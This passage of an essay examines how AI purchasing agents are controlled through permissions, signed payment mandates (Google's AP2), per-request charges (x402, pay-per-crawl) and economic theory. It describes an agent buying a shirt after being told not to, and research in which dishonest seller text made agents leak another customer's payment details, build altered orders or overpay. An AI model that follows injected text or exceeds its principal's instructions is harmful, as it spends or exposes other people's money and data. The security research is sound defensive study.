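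Without revocation, the company can't withdraw a permission when circumstances change. Suppose it lets the agent pay one translator $190 a month for a year, and learns after two payments that the translator has been leaking reports. The agent could still make the other ten payments, totaling $1,900. An insurer or a court could restore that money, but not the secrecy of any further reports the agent sends. Permissions that expire monthly would reduce the risk, though someone would have to keep renewing them.

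The last control is a record of what the principal consented to. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop has an order from the user's account, the payment service has a charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The shop accepted an access token that the user might have approved weeks earlier, and the instruction never left the provider's system.

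Liability rules and most insurance depend on such a record. A card company could refund every disputed purchase without asking for evidence, but some customers would keep the goods and blame the agent, and everyone's fees would have to cover the losses. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. As Fortune explains, it wouldn't expressly require evidence linking those records to the ones kept by the shop and the payment service.

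### Why prices don't stop a hijacked agent

A price discourages an action only if the person who wants the action has to pay. Suppose a records service charges $500 to release a set of customer files. A criminal who could sell the files for only $50 won't buy them. But if the criminal hijacks a company's purchasing agent, he can buy the files with the company's money and make $50 by selling them.

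In general, someone who gains *g* from an action and bears a share *s* of its price *c* will go ahead when

*g > s × c*.

An honest buyer has *s* = 1. The hijacker has *s* = 0, so any gain makes the attack worthwhile, and raising the price to $5,000 only increases the company's loss. If the agent can't spend more than $200, the attack fails because of the spending limit, not the price. When the attacker is also the seller, as with the fake licence fee in Zscaler's test, the attacker receives the money the company pays.

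Charges can still help by giving companies a reason to secure their agents. Suppose a company leaves a $10,000 deposit with a marketplace and forfeits it if its agent causes harm. If the company estimates a 1% chance of this each year, its expected loss is $100 a year. A control that halves the risk is worth up to $50 a year to the company. The deposit encourages the company to buy access controls, but it doesn't replace them. Because the company counts only its own losses, it will spend too little if a leak would cost its customers much more than $10,000.

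### A purchase through Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies several of these controls to a single purchase. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. The first version, from 2025, had an intent mandate for the user's goal, a cart mandate for the chosen items and a payment mandate.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, released in April 2026, specifies a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate, which covers how it pays. Each can be open, setting limits before anyone has chosen a particular order, or closed, authorising one exact order. The open mandates roughly correspond to the old intent mandate, and the closed checkout mandate to the old cart mandate.

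AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the steps for a purchase that the user doesn't watch. For the Korean report, they would go like this:

1. The purchasing agent drafts two open mandates. They allow it to order one translation from any of three named translators and to pay up to $200 before the next evening.
2. A program with no language model in it, called a trusted surface, shows these limits to the employee. The employee confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the program signs the mandates. They contain the purchasing agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
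3. The agent chooses a translator, which signs an order for $120.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order. Both contain a hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
5. The company's digital wallet checks the payment against the limits and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The translator checks the order against the checkout limits, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the order. Each then issues a signed receipt.

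If the employee stays to watch, they approve the exact order and no open mandates are necessary.

In a dispute, an investigator can check that the mandates and receipts match. The company can't plausibly deny setting the $200 limit, and the translator can't deny offering the job for $120. Nobody can move the payment to a different order. But the specification leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others. It also doesn't yet cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so the purchasing agent couldn't use it to let a helper buy on its behalf.

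Limits are easier to write for goods than for services. The checkout mandate can list acceptable items by product code, which works better for a shoe than for a translation that nobody has quoted for yet. The company could leave out the lists of items and sellers, but its agent could then buy anything from any seller for up to $200.

Someone also has to track spending across sellers, because an agent might try to use one $200 mandate with two of them at the same time. AP2 forbids this, and its documentation allows but doesn't require payment companies to reject overlapping mandates. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has published a draft framework that could help. According to its announcement, payment companies, shops and agents would share a record of what the customer authorised, including cumulative budgets and recurring purchases.

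AP2 isn't yet an industry standard. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for authentication standards, began work in April on common specifications based on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes the two as complementary, with AP2 defining how a user gives consent and Verifiable Intent defining how others can check the evidence of that consent. Shops don't have to take part. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a wider shopping protocol that works with AP2, applies the mandates only when both the shop and the agent's platform support them.

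### What the signatures leave open

The signatures can't prove that the agent understood its principal, or that hiring the $120 translator was better than hiring one for $45. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early security test, notes that the protocol gives strong guarantees about what an agent executes but doesn't constrain how it decides. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, adds that a signature can't show the agent was free of outside incentives, such as a commission from the seller.

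AP2's designers accept much of this. Their documentation says that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on the limits in the mandates to bound the damage.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested what a dishonest seller could achieve by changing its product descriptions. They used the inexpensive Gemini models that AP2's sample agents run on:

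| What the agent did | Success rate | Trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetched another customer's payment details | 90% | 50 |
| Built an order that didn't match what the seller had displayed | 56% | 50 |
| Chose a more expensive product than the user needed | 73.3% | 90 |

These are rates for a persistent attacker and an undefended agent. The researchers revised the text of the first two attacks twice, and success rates rose from 32% to 90% for the first and from 14% to 56% for the second.

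The first attack worked because the agent asks the wallet for payment details by giving a customer's email address, before any mandate exists. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, since the agent can name an account it has no right to use. Louck and colleagues fixed it by no longer letting the agent choose the account. For the second attack, they had software compare each order with what the seller had displayed. In their tests, the two fixes stopped both attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchases.

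The third attack is harder to stop. The seller's text gave the agent no instructions and only made false claims about the products, so the agent's own reasoning led it to the more expensive one. The result varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Chose the more expensive product |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
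| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Opus 5 often checked the claim with the seller or suggested a third product, so models can learn to resist this. But a newer or more expensive model wasn't reliably safer, and a seller can't tell from a valid mandate which kind of agent signed it. Google's assistant, a consumer product, showed the same weakness. When it read the false claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive item in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording, and it never did so without the claim.

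Limits in the mandate stopped some of the damage when Louck and colleagues applied them to successful attacks on 27 models. A list of allowed payees blocked all 634 payments redirected to someone else, and a spending ceiling set at the displayed price blocked all 534 inflated charges. The ceiling let through all 597 orders with an unrequested extra, because the total hadn't changed. One of AP2's two sample agents sets such limits, but the other, which handles purchases that a user confirms in person, leaves them empty.

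Neither the signatures nor the researchers' comparison with the displayed products stopped a false claim from changing the agent's choice. The comparison accepted all 68 such orders they checked, since each contained a real product at its real price. They then added a rule that asks the user to confirm any purchase that costs more than the cheapest suitable product. The rule flagged all 68 orders, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product where the user hadn't stated a budget, and none of the eight where the user had. Stating a budget therefore avoids a lot of prompts, but an agent could still overpay within it.

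Other studies looked for weaknesses in the design instead of measuring how often attacks work. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight of them high in at least one way of deploying it. It showed that all eight were feasible, using a test system built for the study because no complete public deployment existed. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a program that checks mathematically whether a protocol provides the guarantees it claims. Across AP2 and three other protocols, it found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies, plus 46 cases that reproduced known problems or calibrated the method. In many, every step was valid by itself, but the payment or the service no longer matched what the user had authorised.

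This shows that a valid mandate is weak evidence that the principal wanted the purchase, but none of this measures how much real customers have lost.

### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

If the translator never delivers, the company has an ordinary complaint against a seller. With OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, merchants handle delivery and returns, and existing card protections still apply, according to Wagman. The user also has to approve every purchase, which for now avoids some of the harder disputes.

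Those arise when the agent stays within its limits, the seller delivers exactly what the agent ordered, and the principal still doesn't want it. Wagman, who founded an AI company and is a fellow at Harvard, gives the example of a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The loss could fall on the user, the agent's provider, the airline, the platform that ranked the flights or the payment company. Wagman says no rule currently decides which of them bears it.

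One way to decide who should bear a loss is to ask who could have prevented it most easily. If a translator made false claims about its rivals, it could have avoided the loss by telling the truth. If the agent ignored a clear instruction, its provider was probably in the best position to prevent that. A company that gave its agent no spending limit could have set one in a minute. The card industry took a similar approach when it introduced chips. It made whichever party hadn't adopted them bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade. A clear rule would also help insurers estimate what each party might owe.

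Private companies may find it hard to agree on such a rule. They all benefit from a shared payment format, as Wagman points out, but each would prefer the losses to fall on someone else.

American Express has gone further than most by promising that "in the future" it will protect eligible customers from charges caused by agent error. The agent must be registered and must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated instructions, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). The customer must first try to return the purchase where possible.

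In October, American Express published a method for recording a customer's instructions to an agent. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* explains that the customer approves details such as the seller and the maximum budget. The agent then gets a payment credential limited by those instructions, so it never uses the real card number. ABC Money reports that the framework had no live integrations.

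The promise has a large exception, because American Express may refuse claims when the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. This is understandable, since nobody can check whether a translation was the best one under $200, but it makes the cover weakest when the customer relies most on the agent's judgement. The customer can get better cover by giving more exact instructions, but that leaves the agent with less to decide.

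### Tests before entry

Another approach is to keep unreliable agents out of the market, or at least away from large sums. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes that agents earn economic permissions by passing tests. At the lowest of five levels, an agent can only do small, pre-approved tasks. Higher levels let it accept contracts with checkable goals, negotiate its own contracts, hire other agents and finally modify itself. Each level has a larger budget than the one below.

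Three tests determine the level. One measures whether the agent keeps to its instructions when they arrive in shortened form. Another measures whether it rejects invented facts. The third puts it through an ethical argument and measures how it responds. Each score qualifies the agent for a level, and the agent gets the lowest of the three:

*level = min(level for instructions, level for facts, level for ethics)*.

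Suppose the third level requires a score of 0.7 on every test. A translation agent that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 doesn't qualify. An agent loses its certificate if its developer changes the model. If an agent hires a helper, the helper must have passed at the level the task requires, and the hiring agent is liable for the helper's violations.

Scores also decline over time, and random audits can lower an agent's level sooner. After *t* days, a score *R* counts as *R × e^(−λt)*. With *λ* at 1% a day, a score of 0.8 falls below 0.7 after about 13 days, and the agent must then retake the tests. This kind of decline is fastest at first and then slows, the opposite of what Baxi says, so a market meant to run on trust in recent certificates would need a different formula.

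Baxi proves that an agent can never owe more in contract penalties than the budget for its level. The proof is sound, but the result is modest because the rules already forbid an agent from taking on contracts whose penalties exceed that budget. It also leaves out harm not covered by a contract, such as a leak of the company's customer files.

The tests may not measure what a market needs either. In the ethics test, a model scores zero unless it changes its position or loses confidence, even though part of the pressure comes from invented authorities. Many buyers would prefer a purchasing agent that kept its position under such pressure. In Baxi's earlier work, only seven models took that test, and four passed.

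Support for the scheme comes mainly from proofs and earlier tests of individual models. Neither shows how a market would behave if agents had to qualify before trading, whether developers would train models to pass the tests without making them safer, or how many honest agents would fail. American Express's plan to cover registered agents is closer to real use, but registration only identifies which agent is acting and doesn't assess its judgment.

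### What the controls cost

Critics of heavy controls argue that such controls can remove the benefits a market is supposed to bring. Hayek's argument depends on buyers finding sellers and uses that nobody had planned for. A list of three approved translators prevents payments to fraudsters, but it also excludes a fourth translator who has a perfect glossary and is available. The agent is little more than what Wagman calls "a faster checkout button" if the employee has to approve every purchase.

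Some work may not fit the controls. Baxi's market accepts only tasks whose results a machine can verify, which Baxi says deliberately excludes open-ended creative work, exploratory research and strategy without a well-defined goal. A program can check that a translation is in English and has the right number of pages, but not that it reads well or gets the tone right. The remaining purchases would mostly be standard ones, for which a fixed price list might work as well as a market.

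Certification also favours large sellers, because it costs about the same however much work they do. Suppose a test costs $500 and a translator makes $5 per job. The translator needs 100 jobs to recover the cost, while one that does 10,000 jobs pays only 5 cents on each. If the certificate lasts only 13 days, as in the example above, a small translator may never recover it. Bonds similarly disadvantage anyone who can't tie up $198 for every job.

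But weak controls cause problems too. Miller and Drexler argued that without capability security, every program would have to check the legitimacy of every message it received, which would be too much work for small programs. A common payment format can also help small sellers, who would otherwise have to support a different system for each large agent company. And a market that loses its buyers to fraud, as Agent Bazaar began to, is no use to newcomers.

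The objection is much stronger against controls on who may trade than against controls on what a single trade can cost. A new seller can easily work with spending limits, revocation and single-use payment tokens, but lists of approved payees and entry tests can exclude it altogether. The company could therefore let its agent spend up to $20 with any translator and up to $200 with one with a good record. If it tried ten newcomers a month and two cheated, it would lose at most $40, which might be a reasonable price for finding a better supplier.

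This works for a report that the company has already published. If the report is confidential, a $20 limit does almost nothing to reduce what the company could lose to a dishonest translator, so the newcomer will need to earn the company's trust some other way before the agent sends the text.

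## Charging for access instead of refusing it

A $20 limit lets the company try a translator it knows nothing about. Similarly, a website owner can let unknown agents in if they pay for each request. Card networks are poorly suited to these payments, which are often a cent or less. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) points out that Stripe's standard US card rate is 2.9% plus 30 cents, so a seller would pay about 30 cents in fees to collect one cent.

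### One request through x402

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced an alternative called x402 in May 2025, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026). The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's designers reserved in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. Suppose a translation agent wants to look up a legal term in an online dictionary that charges one cent per entry. As Coinbase describes the process, it would go like this:

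1. The agent requests the entry.
2. The dictionary's server answers that payment is required, and gives the price, the account to pay and the currencies it accepts.
3. The agent signs a payment of one cent and sends the request again with the signed payment attached.
4. The server asks a payment service, called a facilitator, to verify the payment.
5. The server looks up the entry.
6. The facilitator settles the payment on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, usually in USDC, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar.
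7. The server sends the entry and confirms the payment.

The agent needs no account with the dictionary. The server still grants or refuses access, but based on payment. It receives proof that a wallet has paid, but no information about whose agent it was or whether the principal approved. Any limit set by the principal has to apply before the agent signs, such as through a spending mandate or a wallet that holds very little. The limit also has to cover total spending, since an agent stuck in a loop could spend $200 one cent at a time.

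The facilitator verifies the payment before the server does the work but settles it afterwards, so if the buyer's wallet is empty by then, the seller isn't paid. Buyers can lose money too. In a test reported in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026), someone else triggered the settlement early, and the buyer paid but received another demand for payment instead of the data. Buyers also can't check that the facilitator is behaving correctly.

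x402 has powerful backers. A foundation to manage the standard launched in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, according to the Linux Foundation, which hosts it. Whether agents are buying much through it is another matter.

### How much of the traffic is real

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to June 2026 on Base, a blockchain network that Coinbase started. To separate purchases from artificial traffic, the researchers traced where the money came from and where it went next. The usual signs of fake trading don't distinguish the two, because a genuine agent may also make thousands of identical payments at regular intervals.

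| Type of payment | Share of payments | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to the same group of linked wallets | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed: the recipient was outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves, and all three stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025. In the largest internal group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which sent 98% of the money back to whoever had funded the wallets. Some internal payments may be real sales, because a company that manages wallets for its customers would produce a similar pattern. The unattributed payments may include more artificial ones. Only $187,861 of the unattributed money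 is known to have reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue.

Most of the sellers in that catalogue earned little. Its 25,163 listings on Base led to 811 recipients, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10.

Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce the whole count for about $355,583 in network fees, or a quarter of a cent per payment. The facilitators pay those fees, so the fees don't discourage the people generating the traffic. For the same reason, a high price doesn't discourage an attacker who is spending a hijacked company's money.

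A second estimate comes from TRM Labs, which sells tools for monitoring blockchain payments. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, found $52.7 million in x402 payments on three networks since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. The rest could come from ordinary scripts, since x402 works the same way for any program. The tests may miss some agents because they classify a wallet that always pays the same price as a script, and an agent that often buys from the dictionary might pay the same price each time.

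The analytics firm Artemis is more optimistic about the trend. According to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*, it classed an average of 64% of x402 transactions as artificial between November 2025 and February 2026. Four Pillars reports elsewhere that the share has fallen from about 90% early on to between 20% and 30%. But Artemis keeps the details of its method secret so that traders can't evade it, which makes these figures hard to compare with the others. x402 clearly works as a way to pay, but the independent studies suggest that confirmed purchases by agents are still tiny.

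### Charging crawlers

Cloudflare began a similar experiment in July 2025 for crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages in bulk for search engines and AI companies. *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) explains that a site's owner sets one price per request for the whole site, then chooses whether to allow, charge or block each crawler. A crawler can send a maximum price with its request. If the site charges 2 cents, a crawler with a maximum of 5 cents pays 2 and gets the page, while one with a maximum of 1 cent gets a 402 response with the price. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the site.

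This system still checks permissions before it charges for access. The crawler has to sign its requests so that nobody else can run up charges in its name, and since late 2025 the signature has had to cover the price the crawler offers, according to Cloudflare's documentation. The site's firewall and bot-blocking rules run before the pricing rule, so a crawler they reject can't pay for access. A site owner can also choose to charge a crawler that has no billing account with Cloudflare, which has the same effect as blocking it.

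Uptake has been slow. Pay-per-crawl was still in a closed beta a year after launch, according to Press Gazette's *Cloudflare says bot blocking is fuelling publisher AI deals*. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026), which tested a pricing method on a German hardware site, relied on assumptions about what crawlers would pay because there was so little sales data in April 2026. TollBit, a competing service, is on more than 7,000 publishers' sites, but Press Gazette reports that its revenue isn't yet enough to make a big difference to a publisher's annual results.

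Cloudflare is also trying Pay Per Use, which pays a site when its content appears in an answer instead of when a crawler fetches it. In *Making AI search smarter*, a Cloudflare post from July 2026, Conroy justifies the change by calling crawling a crude measure of value, because an AI company may fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Use is a better measure but harder to check. A site can count requests to its own server, but Pay Per Use relies on the uses that buyers report (Southern 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*), and a buyer that underreports pays less.

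A separate product, the Monetization Gateway, lets sites that use Cloudflare charge for any page, dataset or tool through x402 (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). By October it was in a closed beta. Search Engine Journal's *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You* reports that Amazon's cloud business added x402 charging to its own firewall in June 2026. It also warns that a site that charges may disappear from AI answers that would have sent it customers, though no public study has measured how often this happens.

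So far, blocking seems to have earned publishers more than per-request charges have. Neil Vogel, who runs the publisher People Inc, told investors that AI companies were negotiating because People Inc could block almost all of them. Cloudflare says many of its other customers have negotiated better deals by blocking, though it sells the blocking tools. A price list alone is weaker because, as *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) acknowledges, it doesn't stop a crawler that disguises itself as a person.

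Chowdhury proposes a file in which a site lists different terms for different uses. In one example, an AI company can pay a fifth of a cent per request to train on a site's ordinary articles. An agent acting for a subscriber can read premium articles for one cent each, but nobody may train on them at any price. The site's server can enforce payment before it delivers a page, but it can't control what happens to the text afterwards, so the site may still need a contract and a way to detect violations.

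### Ethereum's fees

Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs, has charged for computation since 2015. Every operation uses a set number of units of gas, and whoever submits a transaction pays for the gas it uses. A simple transfer takes 21,000 units, while setting up a basic programmable account takes 381,489, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026). If gas costs two billionths of an ether per unit, the transfer costs 0.000042 ether and the account about 0.00076. A program stuck in a loop stops when it has used the gas its user agreed to pay for.

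Ethereum adds transactions to the ledger in batches called blocks. Since 2021 a formula has set a base price for gas. The price rises when blocks are fuller than a target and falls when they are emptier. A full block holds twice the target and raises the price by 12.5%, so six full blocks in a row roughly double it. Users can add a tip to have their transactions included sooner. The price mostly keeps demand near the target, but each block also has an absolute limit on how much it can hold.

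The fee pays for computation and gives the payer no rights over anyone else's property. A transaction that moves ether out of an ordinary account must be signed with that account's private key, and without that signature the network rejects it, however large the fee. The fee also doesn't protect the owner from a thief who has stolen the key, because the thief pays the same fee the owner would.

An ordinary Ethereum account has a single key that controls everything in it, so a company that gives its purchasing agent the key gives it control of the whole balance. Programmable accounts can set their own rules for accepting transactions, such as a daily spending limit. Ethereum's long record is good evidence that a price can ration computing among strangers, but only alongside a strict permission system that determines who owns what.

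### A proposal for priced capabilities

*Capability-Priced Micro-Markets* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) proposes combining permissions and prices for agents in one system. A project called NANDA supplies signed tokens and a directory of agents. Each token permits its holder to use a service and certifies what the service can do. Agents would negotiate and commit to terms through a ten-step procedure, then pay through 402 responses. To hire a translator, for example, an agent would find one in the directory, check its token, agree on terms and pay.

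The paper models buyers and sellers who meet repeatedly and learn about each other's costs and abilities. It claims to prove that their prices settle at a constrained Radner equilibrium, a kind of market balance for traders with different information. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the precision required, so each hundredfold reduction in error adds the same number of rounds. The paper also defines a "privacy elasticity of demand", which relates the price of an agent's service to how much information the agent discloses.

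Huang and colleagues don't report testing the system with real or simulated agents, and leave that to future work. The proof relies on assumptions about how rationally agents behave, which experiments give reason to doubt. In Magentic Marketplace, for example, agents usually took the first offer they received. The claim that tokens will stop agents from advertising services they can't provide is also too strong, because a signature shows who vouched for a translation agent, and whoever vouched for it may be wrong. Huang and colleagues note that such an agent might do well on technical documents and badly on everyday language.

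### Prices or limits when costs are uncertain

Suppose agents slow down an online dictionary at busy times, and its owner wants them to make fewer lookups. The owner can charge for each lookup or cap the total. If the owner knew exactly what lookups were worth to the agents, both methods could produce the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which method is better when a regulator has to choose before knowing the costs.

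Let *q* be the number of lookups the agents give up. Giving them up has a cost *C* to the agents and a benefit *B* to everyone who uses the dictionary. The expected advantage of a price over a limit is

*Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)*.

- *Δ* is the expected net benefit with the best price minus the expected net benefit with the best limit, so a positive value favours the price.
- *σ²* is the variance of the agents' marginal cost, which measures how uncertain the owner is about what it costs them to give up one more lookup.
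- *C″* is how quickly that marginal cost rises as agents give up more lookups.
- *B″* is how quickly the benefit of giving up one more lookup changes. It is normally negative, because the first cuts help most.

The formula has two parts. With a price, agents cut back a lot on days when that is cheap for them and only a little when it is expensive, which saves *σ²/(2C″)* on average. But the total then varies from day to day, and this variation changes the result by *B″σ²/(2C″²)*, a loss when *B″* is negative. With *C″* = 2, two values of *B″* give opposite answers:

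| *B″* | Saving from letting agents adjust | Loss from a varying total | Advantage of the price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.25*σ²* | 0.125*σ²* | +0.125*σ²* |
| −6 | 0.25*σ²* | 0.75*σ²* | −0.5*σ²* |

The price does better in the first case and the limit in the second. More uncertainty makes the choice matter more but never changes which option is better. The formula applies when marginal costs and benefits are roughly linear near the target and any uncertainty about benefits is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

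Weitzman was writing about the regulation of firms, so applying the formula to agents is an inference. When a server has plenty of spare capacity, each additional lookup slows the others by about the same small amount, so *B″* is close to zero, which favours a price. Near the server's maximum, a few more lookups could make it fail for everyone. The harm rises steeply there, so *B″* is strongly negative and a limit is safer. Ethereum's combination of a price and a maximum block size fits this reasoning. The price adjusts with every block, so a wrong price lasts a much shorter time than one that Weitzman's regulator has to set in advance.

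The same reasoning favours limits for rare, severe harm when the danger rises sharply beyond some point, as it might if thousands of agents placed orders with one hospital pharmacy at once. The company should also forbid leaks of customer files, but for the simpler reason that the right number of leaks is zero. The formula doesn't fit leaks because the first copy causes most of the damage and later copies add little, so the marginal harm falls instead of rising.

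### Permits that agents can trade

Tradable permits combine the two methods. A regulator sets the total amount allowed, issues permits that add up to it and lets holders trade them. The United States has used them since the 1990s to reduce sulphur dioxide pollution from power stations.

For example, suppose the dictionary can handle 100 lookups a minute, and its owner gives two translation agents permits for 50 each. An additional lookup is worth 3 cents to the first agent and 1 cent to the second. If the second agent sells the first 20 permits for 2 cents each, each agent gains 20 cents a minute, and the server's load stays the same. The owner doesn't need to know what the lookups are worth to either agent.

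This works because it doesn't matter which agent makes a lookup, but the harm from access to confidential files depends on who reads them. An agent couldn't sell an AgentCap token, because no other agent can use it. A company could safely let agents trade computing time or request quotas, but it would have to approve each new holder of a permission to read customer files, which would remove most of the benefit of a market. A rich buyer could also collect permits to keep competitors out, so the dictionary might limit how many each agent can hold.

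### Consent beforehand or damages afterwards

If an owner can set any price, charging an agent is close to refusing it, because the owner can ask for more than the agent can pay. Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) draws the more important distinction, between property rules and liability rules. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must first get the owner's consent, at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they can take it without asking and pay damages set by a court or other outsider. The law forbids the sale of a third group of things, even if the owner agrees.

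x402 and pay-per-crawl follow a property rule, because the seller names a price and the server withholds the page until the buyer accepts. A market that lets agents do as they like and takes harm out of their deposits follows a liability rule.

Calabresi and Melamed argued that liability rules are useful when getting consent would cost too much. In their example, a town wants to turn land with 1,000 owners into a park. Each owner can hold out for more money, so the sale may fail even if the town values the land more than they do. A court can set the price instead, but it may misjudge the land's value. AI companies that want millions of web pages face a similar problem, which is one argument for letting them copy first and pay later.

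Automatic payment weakens that argument. If each site posts a price that software can read, an agent can get consent from 1,000 sites in seconds. It can also skip any site that charges too much, unless that site has something the others lack. Consent is still hard to get when the terms are complicated or nobody knows who owns the material.

### When a price fails

Suppose a data broker sells home addresses to agents for one cent each. As with the customer files, any harm falls on people outside the deal. A tax on each sale could in principle make the buyer pay for that harm, but someone would have to work out how large the harm is.

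Selling an address usually does no harm, but it could lead to the death of someone hiding from a violent former partner. The broker doesn't know which addresses are dangerous to sell, and a court setting damages afterwards would have no market price to go by. An amount based on the average harm would be far too high for most sales and far too low for the few that cause serious harm.

Even a correct price won't deter a payer who can't cover it. Suppose a small firm's agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 million in harm, and the firm has assets of $50,000. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $50. It wouldn't spend $1,000 a year on a control that removed the risk, even though that would prevent $10,000 a year in expected harm. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance would help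 if the insurer charged according to the risk, but the insurer would need the same estimate of harm that the broker and the court lack.

With a permission, no one has to make that estimate. Someone still has to decide which agents may see the addresses and for what purpose, such as delivering a parcel the resident ordered. The server can then refuse every other agent, whatever it offers.

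## Forecasts of which arrangement will prevail

Few forecasters expect permissions or prices to disappear. Forecasters disagree about how much work agents will buy and sell rather than keep within one company, and about who will decide which agents may take part. Several forecasters work for companies with a stake in the outcome.

### A market with a controlled border

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, classifies agent economies by origin and permeability. Origin refers to whether people build the agent economy on purpose or it grows as they adopt agents. Permeability is how much events in the agent economy affect the human one, and vice versa.

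| Origin | Low permeability | High permeability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Built on purpose | A sealed trial | A designed market that serves real customers |
| Grew without a plan | Agents mostly trade with each other because dealing with people is impractical | Agents buy and sell in the ordinary economy |

"Virtual Agent Economies" (Tomašev et al., 2025) predicts that, without deliberate intervention, software agents will come to trade in a market that nobody designed and that is permeable, meaning that money and goods move easily between it and the human economy. Permeability depends on many people's choices, so no single company or government controls it. The paper warns that a crash among agents could therefore spread to the human economy before anyone stopped it.

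One proposed remedy is a separate currency for agents, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money. A company that converts only $200 a month can't lose more than that from its purchasing budget if the agent market crashes. But these limits protect only money, so a translation agent paid in the separate currency can still leak a confidential report.

They also suggest giving every user an equal amount of the currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing time. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of a fair auction is that nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own. They acknowledge that a better agent may still get more for the same amount, as the stronger model did in Anthropic's trial among its employees. They recommend trying these designs first on small, well-defined problems, such as running a university campus's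 energy grid.

### Bidding for work, with narrow permissions

Three of the same researchers later described how agents might divide up work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose hubs where agents advertise tasks and others bid for them. For the translation job, the process would go like this:

1. The purchasing agent splits the job into parts whose results someone can check.
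2. It advertises each part, and translators reply with a price, a completion time and possibly a bond.
3. It checks the bidders' credentials and agrees a contract with the best one.
4. The winner gets access only to what its part requires, and can pass on only a narrower version of that access.
5. If the winner's reputation suddenly drops, software cancels its permissions and those of any helpers.

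Routine, reversible jobs could use standing permissions. Riskier ones would need access that lasts for a single task, sometimes with a person's approval.

The proposal uses a market for allocation and permissions for access. The researchers argue that a central registry of agents is unlikely to scale, and that a central orchestrator could become a bottleneck and a single point of failure. They report no experiment that tests either claim. A bidding hub also retains some central control, because its operator must decide which agents may bid.

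Splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't always make it easier to check. The purchasing agent could divide the Korean report into sentences, but a buyer who can't read Korean can't check a sentence any more easily than a page.

Like Miller and Drexler, the researchers recognise that some tasks are too small to be worth negotiating over. They also find that A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, does not verify reports that a task is complete, and that AP2 has no built-in way to hold a payment until the work passes a check.

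### Why cheaper transactions could favour either side

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, that agents could greatly reduce the transaction costs that Coase used to explain why firms exist. They therefore expect firms to change which things they make and which they buy. They predict three stages: agents first help with tasks in existing workflows, then people shift towards judgement and oversight, and finally firms redesign the work around what agents can do.

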